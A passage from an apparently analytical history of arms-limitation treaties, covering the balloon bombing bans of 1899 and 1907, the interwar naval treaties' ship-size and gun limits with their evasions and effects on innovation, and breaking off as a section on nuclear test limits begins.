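Other limits from the two conferences suggest that the balloon ban's expiry date mattered less than what governments expected from the weapon. Taken alone, the ban's history could suggest that an expiry date defeats a limit on weapons, because states observe the limit while the weapon is useless and drop it when the weapon starts to work.

Russia offered short terms for other limits in 1899, but this was not enough to win over governments that expected the weapons to be valuable. Its proposal to cap the calibre of naval guns for three or five years failed because the United States, Germany and Italy refused, though seven countries were willing if everyone agreed. The delegates also considered a ban on automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted. Holls records nine votes for it, six against and six abstentions, with Russia the only great power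 in favour. Efforts to agree a time limit for restrictions on rifles also failed.

The ban on gas shells had no expiry date, but it did no better than the temporary ban on bombing from balloons once armies wanted the weapon. Delegates adopted it before anyone had such a shell in practical use. The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, voted against it because nobody yet knew what the weapon would do, which was much the same reason Crozier gave about balloons. France, Germany and Russia accepted the ban, and Britain joined in 1907. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and both sides later fired gas shells in large numbers.

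The second balloon ban was to last until the close of the third peace conference, which Scott expected in about 1915. The First World War broke out first and governments never held the conference, so the declaration is still formally in force between its parties, including Britain and the United States. It had no effect on the air raids of the war because Germany, France and Russia were not parties to it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* shows that Ethiopia joined in August 1935. Two months later Italy, still not a party, invaded Ethiopia and bombed it from the air.

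Royse concluded that no state in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The balloon ban fits this claim, but states have also limited weapons that worked. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to a ten-year pause in building battleships, then the strongest ships afloat. Governments also protected weapons that didn't work yet. Davis knew of no plans to bomb from balloons in 1907, yet France and Germany refused to rule it out. The great powers were willing to give up bombing from the air while they thought it had no near future, and were no longer willing once they changed their minds.

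The expiry date did make it easier for governments to change course. Any party could have left the 1899 ban by giving a year's notice, and a permanent ban would presumably have had the same clause. But a government has to announce that it is leaving a permanent ban, whereas France and Germany were free after 1905 without doing anything. The timing was also poor. The delegates in 1899 were too early for Makins's first window, because nobody yet understood what aircraft could do. When they met again in 1907, the ban had expired and two rivals had working airships.

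If Gilinsky had won the ten-year term he wanted, the ban would have lasted until September 1910. It would still have bound France and Germany during the second conference, and they would have had to renounce it openly or wait for it to expire. They might well have renounced it, and even if they had waited, the ban would have ended more than a year before Gavotti's flight.

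## Limits on ship size and gun calibre, 1922 to 1936

Battleships in 1921, unlike balloons in 1899, were weapons that militaries valued, and three countries were building bigger ones. This makes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 a harder test of whether a design ceiling can slow innovation.

### The building race

During the First World War, American and Japanese yards kept building battleships while Britain suspended most of its own. The United States had decided in 1916 to match the British fleet, and by the war's end American officials were talking about overtaking it. Japan wanted eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were about as big as battleships but faster. Britain would once have outbuilt both countries, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) on Naval Gazing, a battleship history website.

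Each new ship also tended to be bigger than the last. The calibre of a gun is the inside diameter of its barrel. Naval Gazing's *Main Guns Part 4* (2018) describes how the largest naval calibre went from 12 inches to a planned 18 in barely a decade. The weight of a shell rises roughly with the cube of the calibre, so an 18-inch shell weighs more than three times as much as a 12-inch one. A ship needs to be larger to carry such guns, and larger still to carry armour that can stop shells of the same size.

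In October 1921 Britain ordered four G3 battlecruisers. At 48,000 tons each, they would have been about 15 percent heavier than *Hood*, then the largest warship in the world. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* describes the order as a backup in case the coming negotiations failed. If they did, Britain also planned to order four N3 battleships of the same size, with 18-inch guns.

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened those negotiations in Washington in November and proposed that the naval powers stop work on every capital ship they were building and start no more for ten years. The final treaty defined a capital ship, in practice a battleship or battlecruiser, as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty on 6 February 1922.

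### The rules of the Washington treaty

The text, which Britain published as the Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), set these ceilings for new ships:

| Type of ship | Maximum displacement | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships per country | 8 inches |
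| Other warships, including cruisers | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

A carrier could have at most ten guns above 6 inches, or eight if it displaced more than 27,000 tons, so that no country could add a flight deck to a battleship and classify it as a carrier. The ceilings also applied to warships that the parties' shipyards built for other countries.

The ceiling for capital ships was slightly above what most navies already had. The largest American battleship in service displaced 32,600 tons and the largest Japanese ones 33,800, and both navies already used 16-inch guns. Only *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, was over the limit, and the treaty let Britain keep it. The ceiling therefore had little effect on existing fleets but prevented navies from building a larger next generation of ships.

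The treaty's better-known quantitative limits capped each country's total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. At 35,000 tons per ship, these totals allowed 15 ships each for Britain and the United States, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. France and Italy reserved the right to divide their tonnage into more, smaller ships. The treaty also capped each country's total carrier tonnage. It limited the size of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage, because Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire and the United States and Japan would not accept so many.

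Other rules controlled when navies could build. A country could replace a capital ship or carrier 20 years after its completion, and could lay down (start building) the replacement after 17. But no country could lay down a capital ship until 12 November 1931, with two exceptions. Britain could build two immediately, because it had no modern ships under construction to match the ones its rivals were keeping, and France and Italy could start replacements from 1927. The pause was in effect a ten-year cap of zero on new capital ships and, unlike the ceilings, did not restrict their design.

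The treaty also let a country add up to 3,000 tons to an old capital ship, but only to protect it against aircraft and submarines, for example with thicker decks or with bulges along the hull to absorb torpedo explosions. The country could not alter the side armour or the number, calibre or general mounting of the main guns, although France and Italy had some leeway. Navies wanted to raise their guns to a steeper angle so that they could shoot further, but they disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it. The United States at first thought it did not, but eventually adopted Britain's view that it did.

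### Standard displacement

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. It falls as the ship uses up fuel and stores, so a tonnage limit is ambiguous unless the parties agree on how much of each to count.

The obvious choice was to weigh every ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel and supplies. The American delegates objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and so needed much more fuel than ships that stayed in the Mediterranean, such as Italy's. If fuel counted towards the limit, American designers would have less weight left for guns and armour.

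The parties agreed to measure ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition, provisions and drinking water but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). No working ship is ever in this condition. According to Navypedia, an online catalogue of warships, the British battleship *Nelson* had a standard displacement of 33,313 tons but displaced 41,250 tons fully loaded. Fuel oil accounted for 3,805 tons of the difference, and water for most of the rest.

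### Guns, armour and speed

*Nelson* was one of the two ships that Britain could build during the pause. Its designers had just finished work on the G3 battlecruiser, so comparing the two designs shows what the designers gave up to meet the limit on ship size.

| | G3 (cancelled) | *Nelson* |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 48,000 tons | Limited to 35,000 tons |
| Main guns | Nine 16-inch | Nine 16-inch |
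| Side armour over the magazines | 14 inches | 14 inches |
| Deck armour over the magazines | 8 inches | 6.75 inches |
| Speed | 32 knots | 23 knots |

Naval Gazing puts the real difference in weight at about 10,000 tons, because the navy had measured the G3 differently. The designers kept the guns and most of the armour and gave up nine knots of speed. High speed adds a lot of weight because the power a ship needs rises steeply with speed, and the engines and boilers need armour around them.

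The ceiling also gave designers a strong reason to save weight. They put all three turrets in front of the bridge so that a shorter stretch of hull needed the thickest armour. They used stronger steel, made many fittings from aluminium and laid the deck in Douglas fir instead of teak. The treaty made British engineers more inventive in using the space while stopping their battleships from getting bigger.

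Ship size had limits even without a treaty. Britain had rejected designs larger than the G3 because they would not fit in its docks. The N3 could carry 18-inch guns at the same weight as the G3 only because it was as slow as *Nelson*.

American designers worked out some of these trade-offs in detail in the mid-1930s. Naval Gazing's *The North Carolina Class* (2019) describes the 35 sketches they drew for what became the *North Carolina* class. One version had twelve 14-inch guns, 12.4 inches of side armour and a speed of 27 knots. Raising the speed to 30 knots meant giving up one gun and 2.3 inches of side armour. Giving up another gun would have let the designers add back 3.4 inches of armour. The navy chose a ship close to the slower version.

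### The London treaty of 1930

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and navies began competing to build them. In 1927 the three largest naval powers met in Geneva to end this competition but failed to reach an agreement. Britain wanted many small cruisers, while the United States wanted a low limit on total tonnage that it could use for large ones.

The naval powers tried again in London in 1930, after the world economy collapsed and governments needed to save money. The agreement, reprinted in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, banned new capital ships from 1931 to the end of 1936. France and Italy could still build the replacements they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. For Britain, Japan and the United States, the ban extended the pause in building to almost 15 years, apart from the two British ships.

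The treaty divided cruisers into those with guns above 6.1 inches and those with smaller guns. Both kinds could still displace up to 10,000 tons. The United States could have 18 of the more heavily armed kind, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and each country had a tonnage cap for the lighter kind. France and Italy did not accept these caps.

Submarines got their first design limits, at 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns. Each country could also have three submarines of up to 2,800 tons with guns of up to 6.1 inches, and France could keep an even larger one, with 8-inch guns, that it had already launched. As at Washington, negotiators found it easier to prevent new large ships than to remove existing ones.

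### The London treaty of 1936

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which ended the treaty for all five powers two years later. Japanese delegates attended another conference in London but left when they were refused equality with Britain and the United States. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), this ended the limits on total tonnage.

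Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty that relied mainly on design limits. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the text. The limit for capital ships stayed at 35,000 tons, but their maximum gun calibre fell to 14 inches. The limits for carriers fell to 23,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. Until 1943, the parties could not start building cruisers above 8,000 tons or with guns above 6.1 inches. To stop anyone from building an oversized cruiser and calling it a capital ship, the treaty also banned new capital ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons over the same period.

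Each party had to announce its building programme every year. It also had to send the others each ship's main particulars, including its tonnage, speed and guns, at least four months before laying the ship down. This gave the others some time to respond to a new design before construction began.

Because Japan and Italy had not signed, the treaty allowed its limits to be relaxed in two cases. If any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would return to 16 inches. If a country outside the treaty built or ordered a ship above the treaty's limits, a party could also exceed them after notifying the other parties, consulting them and waiting three months.

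The first of these clauses hurt Britain, the country that had most wanted the lower limit. It had proposed 14 inches because its designers doubted that a fast, well-protected ship with 16-inch guns could be built within 35,000 tons. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Battleship Blogging USS Washington* (2006) recounts that Britain had to order guns early and could no longer change its new *King George V* class by the time the limit rose. The Americans had designed the mountings of the *North Carolina* class to take either size, and in 1937 they switched from twelve 14-inch guns to nine 16-inch ones. But they had designed the armour to resist 14-inch shells, and it was too late to change it.

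The tonnage ceiling lasted only a little longer, until June 1938, when the three parties raised it to 45,000 tons amid reports that Japan was building larger ships. Rogers's *Development of the World's Fastest Battleships* describes how the United States designed the *Iowa* class to that figure. Japan had already laid down *Yamato*, which the Center for Maritime Strategy lists at 64,000 tons with nine 18.1-inch guns.

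### How fast battleships grew

For ships completed before 1922, the table uses the tonnages listed in the Washington treaty. Each navy had measured these in its own way, so small differences mean little. The figures for *North Carolina* and *Iowa* are the limits their designers worked to. Several ships of the 1930s were heavier than their governments declared.

| Ship | Completed | Tons | Largest gun |
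|---|---|---|---|
| *Delaware* (US) | 1910 | 20,000 | 12 inches |
| *Queen Elizabeth* (Britain) | 1915 | 27,500 | 15 inches |
| *Hood* (Britain) | 1920 | 41,200 | 15 inches |
| *Maryland* (US) | 1921 | 32,600 | 16 inches |
| N3 design (Britain) | Never built | About 48,000 | 18 inches |
| *Nelson* (Britain) | 1927 | 33,313 | 16 inches |
| *North Carolina* (US) | 1941 | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | 1941 | 64,000 | 18.1 inches |
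| *Iowa* (US) | 1943 | 45,000 | 16 inches |

The displacement of new American battleships grew by 63 percent between 1910 and 1921, or about 4.5 percent a year. It grew by only about 7 percent in the twenty years between *Maryland* and *North Carolina*. At the earlier rate, an American battleship completed in 1941 would have displaced about 79,000 tons. That figure almost certainly overstates the growth the treaties prevented, since even *Yamato* was smaller and American ships had to fit through the Panama Canal.

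The pace of new designs fell just as sharply. The battleships that the Washington treaty let the United States keep belonged to nine designs completed between 1910 and 1921, one about every 16 months, though some improved only slightly on the one before. The next new American design to enter service was *North Carolina*, in 1941.

The first battleship of each class served as its prototype, so a pause in building was also a pause in full-scale testing. When *North Carolina* went to sea, it shook so badly above 23 knots that one of the devices for aiming its guns was almost useless. Engineers had tested the unusual hull shape on models, but they needed many trips out of New York harbour to cure the vibration, mainly by changing the propellers. A navy that launched a new design every year or two would have had more chances to find such problems early.

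Work on components continued, and new steam engines produced more power in the same space. They helped *North Carolina* reach 27 knots, while *Nelson*, with the same number and calibre of guns, reached only 23. This comparison slightly overstates the engines' effect, because the American ship had thinner side armour. Large guns changed less. According to NavWeaps, the US Navy planned to arm the *Iowa* class with a 16-inch gun that it had first tested in 1918, and designed a new one only after discovering that the old gun's mounting would not fit the ship.

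### Treaty, cost and peace

Shrinking budgets would have slowed battleship building in the 1920s in any case. Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, name both reduced spending and the treaties as challenges for the British, American and Japanese navies after 1919. Naval Gazing argues that the British and American governments would not have tolerated another naval race, and that their fleets would probably have been no larger without the treaties. The agreed totals may even have protected the navies from deeper cuts, because admirals could ask for money to reach them.

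StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* takes the opposite view, arguing that without the treaty each country would have kept building ships in response to the others until Japan ran out of money in the mid-1920s and had to give up or go to war. The treaty's lists lend this some support. They marked 13 unfinished American ships and 6 Japanese ones for disposal, although the two countries later converted four of these into carriers. Both governments had already paid for part of the work, though this doesn't prove they would have finished every ship.

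Guns are better evidence because the decisions about them came so close to the signing. According to NavWeaps, Britain cancelled its three experimental 18-inch guns on 30 January 1922, a week before the treaty. The United States had an 18-inch gun about half built. The treaty restricted only what ships could carry, so the navy could have finished the gun for trials on land. Instead, according to Poynor's *History of the U.S. Navy's Only 18-inch Gun*, it spent $20,000 turning the barrel into a 16-inch test gun. The navy converted the gun back to 18 inches in 1941, and it first fired at that calibre in February 1942. The delay was about twenty years, but the gun never went to sea even when no treaty prevented it, so the United States may not have much needed the weapon.

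Lack of money also doesn't explain why the ships navies built were so close to 35,000 tons. Britain ordered 48,000-ton ships in 1921 but built the smaller *Nelson* under the treaty. American designers counted less ammunition in *North Carolina*'s standard load to stay within the limit, which they would not have needed to do if budgets alone had kept the ship below it.

Cost and the treaty were linked, however, because a shared ceiling let governments economise without falling behind. Britain proposed limiting battleships to 28,500 tons in 1927 and to 25,000 in 1930, largely to save money, but it would not build smaller ships while its rivals built larger ones. The United States refused both times because it thought such ships would be inadequate for a war in the Pacific. Japan had a similar reason to accept the limits on total tonnage. Its economy was less than a fifth the size of America's,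 and the treaty allowed it 60 percent of the American tonnage.

The pause in battleship building probably went further than lack of money alone would have taken it. David Beatty, a British admiral at the Washington conference, wanted to build slowly instead of stopping, partly because private firms needed orders to keep their skills and equipment. He lost the argument, and the long gap badly damaged Britain's battleship industry.

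France and Italy could start new battleships in 1927, when Britain, Japan and the United States could not. Neither did so in the 1920s, which suggests that cost and peace were enough to hold them back. Despite the Depression, France laid down *Dunkerque* in 1932 and Italy began two larger ships in 1934, while the other three countries laid down none until 1937. The comparison is rough, because France and Italy had closer rivals to worry about, including Germany. But it suggests that the treaties mattered less in the 1920s, when few governments wanted to build, than in the 1930s, when some had started again.

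## Cheating, loopholes and redirected effort under the naval treaties

Navies found several ways to build more strength under the treaties than the negotiators of 1922 intended. Some governments built ships over the limit and lied about their weight. Some kept to the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Navies also built cruisers up to the largest size allowed, and moved money and engineers to weapons that the treaties restricted less or not at all. Only the false declarations were plainly cheating, though writers often call all of these practices evasion.

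### False tonnage figures

Japan and Italy broke the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers. Germany, which had not taken part in the Washington conference, agreed with Britain in 1935 to keep its navy to 35 percent the size of Britain's and to observe the same design limits as the other powers. It then understated the weight of its battleships.

| Ship or class | Official tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
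| *Nachi* (Japan) | 10,000 | About 11,250 | About 12 percent |
| *Zara* class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17 percent |
| *Scharnhorst* (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20 percent |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19 percent |

Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes how *Nachi* became overweight. The design was already at the treaty limit when the navy replaced its twin torpedo tubes with triple ones and, in 1928, added a deckhouse for extra living space. The naval staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons, so it knew the ship would break the treaty. During its trials, *Nachi* weighed nearly 1,000 tons more than the revised estimate. About a third of the excess was therefore deliberate, and the rest looks like weight the builders failed to control.

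The official figure for Japan's next four heavy cruisers also looks false. Rikukaigun's *Takao class heavy cruisers* lists them at 9,850 tons standard but 12,781 tons on trial. Japanese warships usually ran their trials with two-thirds of their fuel, which for *Takao* was about 1,700 tons. Subtracting that fuel leaves roughly 11,000 tons.

Italian designers tried to save weight on the *Zara* class by leaving out torpedo tubes and using lighter engines, which Italy had developed for smaller cruisers. But they also gave the ships side armour 150 millimetres thick, compared with 100 over *Takao*'s machinery. Wikipedia's *Zara-class cruiser* puts the finished ships well over 11,000 tons, though Italy declared them at 10,000.

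The German case is the best documented. In November 1935 the German naval attaché in London told the British Admiralty that *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* would each displace 26,000 tons, as Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) records. A German navy memorandum of February 1938, reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*, lists the true figures beside the declared ones. *Scharnhorst*'s true displacement was still below the 35,000-ton ceiling, so the false figure hid how powerful the ship was but did not hide a breach of the limit. *Bismarck*, which the memorandum calls "F", was well over the ceiling.

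A heavier ship floats deeper, so the navy had to falsify draughts as well. It declared 7.5 metres for *Scharnhorst* when the real figure was 8.55. For a later battleship, planned at 56,200 tons, the memorandum lists three possible false tonnages between 43,000 and 46,850, each with a matching draught. One naval office advised against declaring more than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

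Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the German navy, admitted the breach at his trial after the war. In the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, he says that the extra steel went into internal compartments that made the ships harder to sink, and that designers who had not built large warships for years let the weight grow. This may be true of the first four ships, but it can't explain why the navy was already choosing a false tonnage for a ship it had not begun to build.

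*Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, concluded that the evidence did not support the charge against Germany and that the parties appeared to have honoured the naval treaties. Raeder's admission makes that conclusion hard to accept.

### Ships that exploited the wording

The Washington treaty allowed the United States two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. It converted two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, but could not get them much below 36,000 tons. The US Navy applied the 3,000-ton allowance for rebuilding old ships to both, although neither was an existing ship in the ordinary sense, and listed them at 33,000 tons with a note that the figure excluded the allowance. The other parties could therefore see what it had done, which they could not with *Nachi* or *Bismarck*.

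The lower figure also left the United States more tonnage for new carriers under its treaty limit of 135,000 tons. Counting the two ships at 33,000 tons each left 69,000 tons instead of 63,000.

Japan used a gap in the definition of a carrier. The Washington treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, so Japan planned one of about 8,000 tons, *Ryujo*, which would not count against its quota. While *Ryujo* was under construction, the London treaty of 1930 closed the gap by counting carriers of every size. Since the ship would now count anyway, the Japanese navy added a second hangar to carry more aircraft. This made the ship top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild it soon after completion.

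Japan had already built or started the 12 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches that the same treaty allowed it. Its next four, the *Mogami* class, had fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and so counted as light cruisers. The designers made sure that twin 8-inch turrets could later replace the triple 6.1-inch ones. The navy made the change in 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had expired, turning the four light cruisers into heavy ones without breaking the rule on guns. The ships did, however, far exceed the 8,500 tons that Japan had declared for the class.

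The negotiators had meant to separate large cruisers from small ones but divided them only by gun calibre, which left navies free to choose the number of guns. Japan's rivals copied its use of this loophole. The American *Brooklyn* class also had fifteen guns, each of 6-inch calibre, on a displacement of about 10,000 tons.

### The cruiser competition

Unlike the battleship ceiling, the cruiser ceiling led navies to build larger ships, because most existing cruisers were much smaller than 10,000 tons. The negotiators set the limit so high largely because Britain wanted to keep its recently built *Hawkins* class, which was nearly that size and carried 7.5-inch guns. A navy that built a smaller cruiser risked meeting a 10,000-ton one with 8-inch guns, so the maximum became the standard.

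Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016), in *Arms Races in International Politics*, count the large cruisers that each country had built or was building by spring 1926. Britain had nine, Japan had eight, France and Italy had two each, and the United States had not yet started one. After the Geneva conference of 1927 failed to reach agreement on cruisers, Congress authorised 15 in addition to the eight the United States was by then building. Some journalists and naval planners took the dispute as a sign of a coming war between Britain and the United States.

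The political scientist Hedley Bull made this the standard example of what a partial limit can do. *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) quotes him as writing that the 1922 treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines". He added that within two years every signatory was laying down cruisers of the maximum size. The United States took more than four years, but Bull was right about the general shift toward building these cruisers.

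The treaty may not have caused all this building. Mahnken and colleagues attribute most of the work on cruisers, destroyers and submarines to the need to replace ageing ships and to give shipyards enough steady orders to keep their skilled workers. Both needs existed regardless of the treaty. Britain, with an empire to patrol, would have wanted dozens of cruisers under any rules. The treaty does help to explain the cruisers' size. Britain preferred many light cruisers and kept asking its rivals to accept a limit on heavy ones, but it continued to build heavy ones because its rivals had them.

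The ceiling therefore probably sped up cruiser innovation for several years. It gave every navy the same target, well beyond most existing ships, and all five reached it within a few years. After that it held cruiser size down, since nobody openly built a 12,000-ton cruiser while the limit was in force. A ceiling meant to slow development has to be close to what countries already build.

### Carriers, submarines and lighter ships

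Michael Krepon took Bull's point further in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), calling the ten-year pause in battleship building a fiction because competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. That is too strong, because the three largest navies almost stopped building battleships, and a fleet of cruisers could not do a battleship's job. The shift also lowered costs, since a cruiser weighed less than a third as much as a battleship and was far less expensive.

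Submarines were the least restricted of the alternatives. The Washington treaty didn't limit them, and the Naval Submarine League concludes that no interwar conference abolished or meaningfully restricted them. France, which had a small battleship quota, opposed every attempt to abolish them. Its admirals valued the submarine as a weapon against Britain. Raeder's lawyer told the Nuremberg tribunal that France had 96,000 tons of submarines in the mid-1930s, nearly twice the 52,700 tons allowed to Britain.

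The treaties also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, which influenced their design. American planners divided their remaining 69,000 tons by five and designed *Ranger*, the first American ship built as a carrier from the start, to displace 13,800 tons. Because the parties had chosen the limits before anyone knew how big a carrier should be, the United States learned that this was too small by building one of its few carriers of the 1930s at that size. The next two displaced about 20,000 tons each.

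Engineers turned from making hulls bigger to making every part lighter. Besides fitting lighter engines in the *Zara* class, they replaced rivets with welds, which saved the weight of overlapping plates. Germany welded much of the structure of its "pocket battleships", built in the late 1920s and early 1930s under a separate 10,000-ton limit set by the 1919 peace treaty. Japan welded the first *Mogami* cruisers extensively, but their joints cracked and their hulls distorted during trials, so the navy had to strengthen them. The pressure to save weight brought welding into service sooner, and before Japanese yards had mastered it.

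The pocket battleships also show that a treaty limit can lead to a weapon no one would otherwise have designed. Each had six 11-inch guns on a cruiser's hull and was meant to outgun any ship it could not outrun. France responded with the larger and faster *Dunkerque*. Raeder testified that Germany first copied *Dunkerque* and then, on learning that France was building ships with 15-inch guns, adopted the same calibre for *Bismarck*. In under ten years, the limit on Germany's ships had helped to start a new round of competition in large warships.

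British officials understood this danger and tried to use redirection to their advantage. According to Mahnken and colleagues, the Admiralty feared that Germany would build a fleet of novel raiders to attack British merchant ships. It accepted the 1935 agreement largely because Germany promised to follow the common design limits, which would steer German money towards conventional battleships that Britain knew how to fight. Germany did put most of its effort into large surface ships before 1939 and comparatively little into submarines, although the agreement allowed it a submarine force of up to 45 percent of the British total. Hitler and Raeder wanted battleships anyway, so the agreement may only have reinforced their preference. Still, it is a rare case of negotiators choosing where a rival's effort should go. The parties to later nuclear test bans often found out only afterwards where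 effort had been redirected.

### Whether the treaties stimulated innovation

The historian John Kuehn argues that the Washington treaty made the US Navy more inventive. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), an interview about his book of that name, he credits the General Board, a committee of senior officers that had the main say in the design of the fleet. Immediately after the treaty, the board wrote a naval policy based on the treaty's terms and meant to last ten years, which the navy distributed throughout the fleet.

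Kuehn's main example comes from Article XIX of the treaty, which banned new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. American war plans called for a fleet to cross the ocean, retake the Philippines and blockade Japan, but the fleet could no longer count on strong bases there. The board therefore planned a fleet that could bring its bases along, including floating docks big enough to repair warships. Kuehn also cites the modernisation of old battleships under the rebuilding clause, a design for a cruiser with a flight deck, and the long-range submarines that led to the *Gato* class, which sank a great deal of Japanese shipping in the Second World War.

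The floating docks are the best support for his argument because the treaty ruled out the obvious alternative. But Article XIX limited bases, so it offers little evidence of how limits on weapon design work. The battleship work depended more directly on the ceilings, since a navy that could not build new ships had good reason to improve its old ones. The flight-deck cruiser was meant to put more aircraft at sea than the carrier quota allowed, but the United States never built it.

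Most of the underlying technology was already developing independently of the treaties. Hone and Mandeles observe that the British, American and Japanese navies were already struggling in 1919 to fit new technology into their plans and organisations. Britain had completed a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. Before the Washington conference met, Japan had started building one and the United States had begun converting a coal ship into another. Aircraft engines also improved rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s, mostly through work that the naval treaties did not restrict.

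These two views can be reconciled. Kuehn needs to show only that the treaty changed how much attention the carrier and the submarine got, not that it invented them. Navies' plans after the limits collapsed give him some support. Mahnken and colleagues describe a German plan of January 1939 for six battleships of 60,000 tons, an Italian one for nine battleships and three carriers, and a Soviet one for twenty battleships and two carriers. Japan built *Yamato*. Admirals in most countries still wanted battleships first, so without the treaties they would probably have bought more of them in the 1920s and had less left to spend on other ships.

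The exception is weight, because a fixed tonnage gave designers a strong reason to save it, as with *Nelson*. Pen and Sword Books' description of John Jordan's history of the treaty fleets says the limits led to many ingenious attempts to get the most power out of a given size. A tonnage limit can delay larger ships while speeding up the development of almost everything inside them.

### What other governments knew

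None of the naval treaties provided for inspectors, and the 1968 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found no sign that the negotiators had considered any. Governments relied on their attachés, who could count a ship's guns and estimate its length but could not weigh it. Standard displacement, which excluded fuel, was even harder to judge because an observer on the quay could not tell how much fuel weight to subtract.

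The study found more known violations of treaties with elaborate inspection than of treaties without any, and attributed this to victors having imposed the inspected treaties on defeated countries. That is probably part of the reason, but another must be that inspectors find violations that might otherwise stay hidden. The case against Germany rests on a document that came to light only after the country's defeat.

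According to Mahnken and colleagues, the Admiralty had learned by 1936 and 1937 that Italy and Germany were cheating on tonnage, but it chose not to protest. It thought the treaties would help Britain more in the long run than a few overweight ships would harm it, and it trusted British seamanship and engineering to make up the difference.

Under the usual rules, the only real penalty for a proven violation was that it freed the other parties from the treaty, so Britain could punish Italy or Germany only by putting its own agreements at risk. That made a protest unattractive, because Britain needed its rivals to build slowly, even if they were lying about what they built. British capacity for building warships had fallen by half between 1929 and 1935, and until about 1941 the yards could replace old ships but not enlarge the fleet much.

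American intelligence on Japan was worse. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class*, a wartime recognition card, still gives the official figure of 10,000 tons. Its *Atago Class* (1942), dated ten months after Pearl Harbor, lists the *Takao* class at 9,850 tons, although a 1940 refit had brought two of the ships to 13,400. Sailors used such cards to identify ships, so the cards may have repeated published figures that analysts doubted. But British and American intelligence also expected Japan's new battleships to displace 45,000 tons and carry 16-inch guns, and *Yamato* far exceeded both figures. By then Japan had left the treaties, so hiding its ships broke no agreement.

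### Effect on the naval balance

The false declarations gave Japan a useful but modest advantage. If the eight cruisers of the *Nachi* and *Takao* classes were each about 1,250 tons overweight, Japan gained 10,000 tons, the equivalent of one more treaty cruiser. The extra weight, spread over eight ships as torpedoes and equipment, may have been worth more in a fight than one additional ship, but it did not come close to offsetting the six more heavy cruisers that the 1930 treaty allowed the United States.

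Germany's lies about tonnage gave it stronger ships, but not a larger battle fleet than Britain had agreed to. The 35 percent ratio allowed it 183,750 tons of capital ships. At their true weights, *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau*, *Bismarck* and *Bismarck*'s sister ship *Tirpitz* came to 146,000 tons, and the three pocket battleships added a nominal 30,000. This agrees with Raeder's claim that Germany stayed within the total until the war. Four months after the German memorandum, the other powers raised their own limit to 45,000 tons per ship, which would have allowed *Bismarck*'s extra tonnage.

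Naval Gazing makes the best case that the limits constrained even governments that broke them. A country could pass off a cruiser of about 12,000 tons as a 10,000-ton ship, but any attaché would have noticed one with 20,000 tons and 10-inch guns. Countries could therefore cheat by about as much as an outsider might misjudge a ship's tonnage. That margin was much larger in tons for battleships than for cruisers, but similar as a share of the ship's total tonnage.

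Decisions that the treaties allowed affected the naval balance more than violations did. In 1936 the United States did not plan to reach its treaty limits until 1942. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation at London in 1930, later blamed Congress and the President for this, and said the treaty had not prevented them from building. Britain lost shipyards because of the Depression and a pause in building that it had strictly observed, and this hurt it more than the extra 6,700 tons in *Bismarck* did.

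## Limits on the place and size of nuclear tests, 1958 to 1990

The first nuclear limits restricted the explosions needed to test warheads but left governments free to design them, whereas the naval treaties had restricted ships and guns and let navies test components freely. The nuclear powers paused testing in 1958, then signed a treaty in 1963 limiting where they could test and another in 1974 limiting how large a test could be.

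The yield of a nuclear explosion is its size, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

### Why both sides paused in 1958

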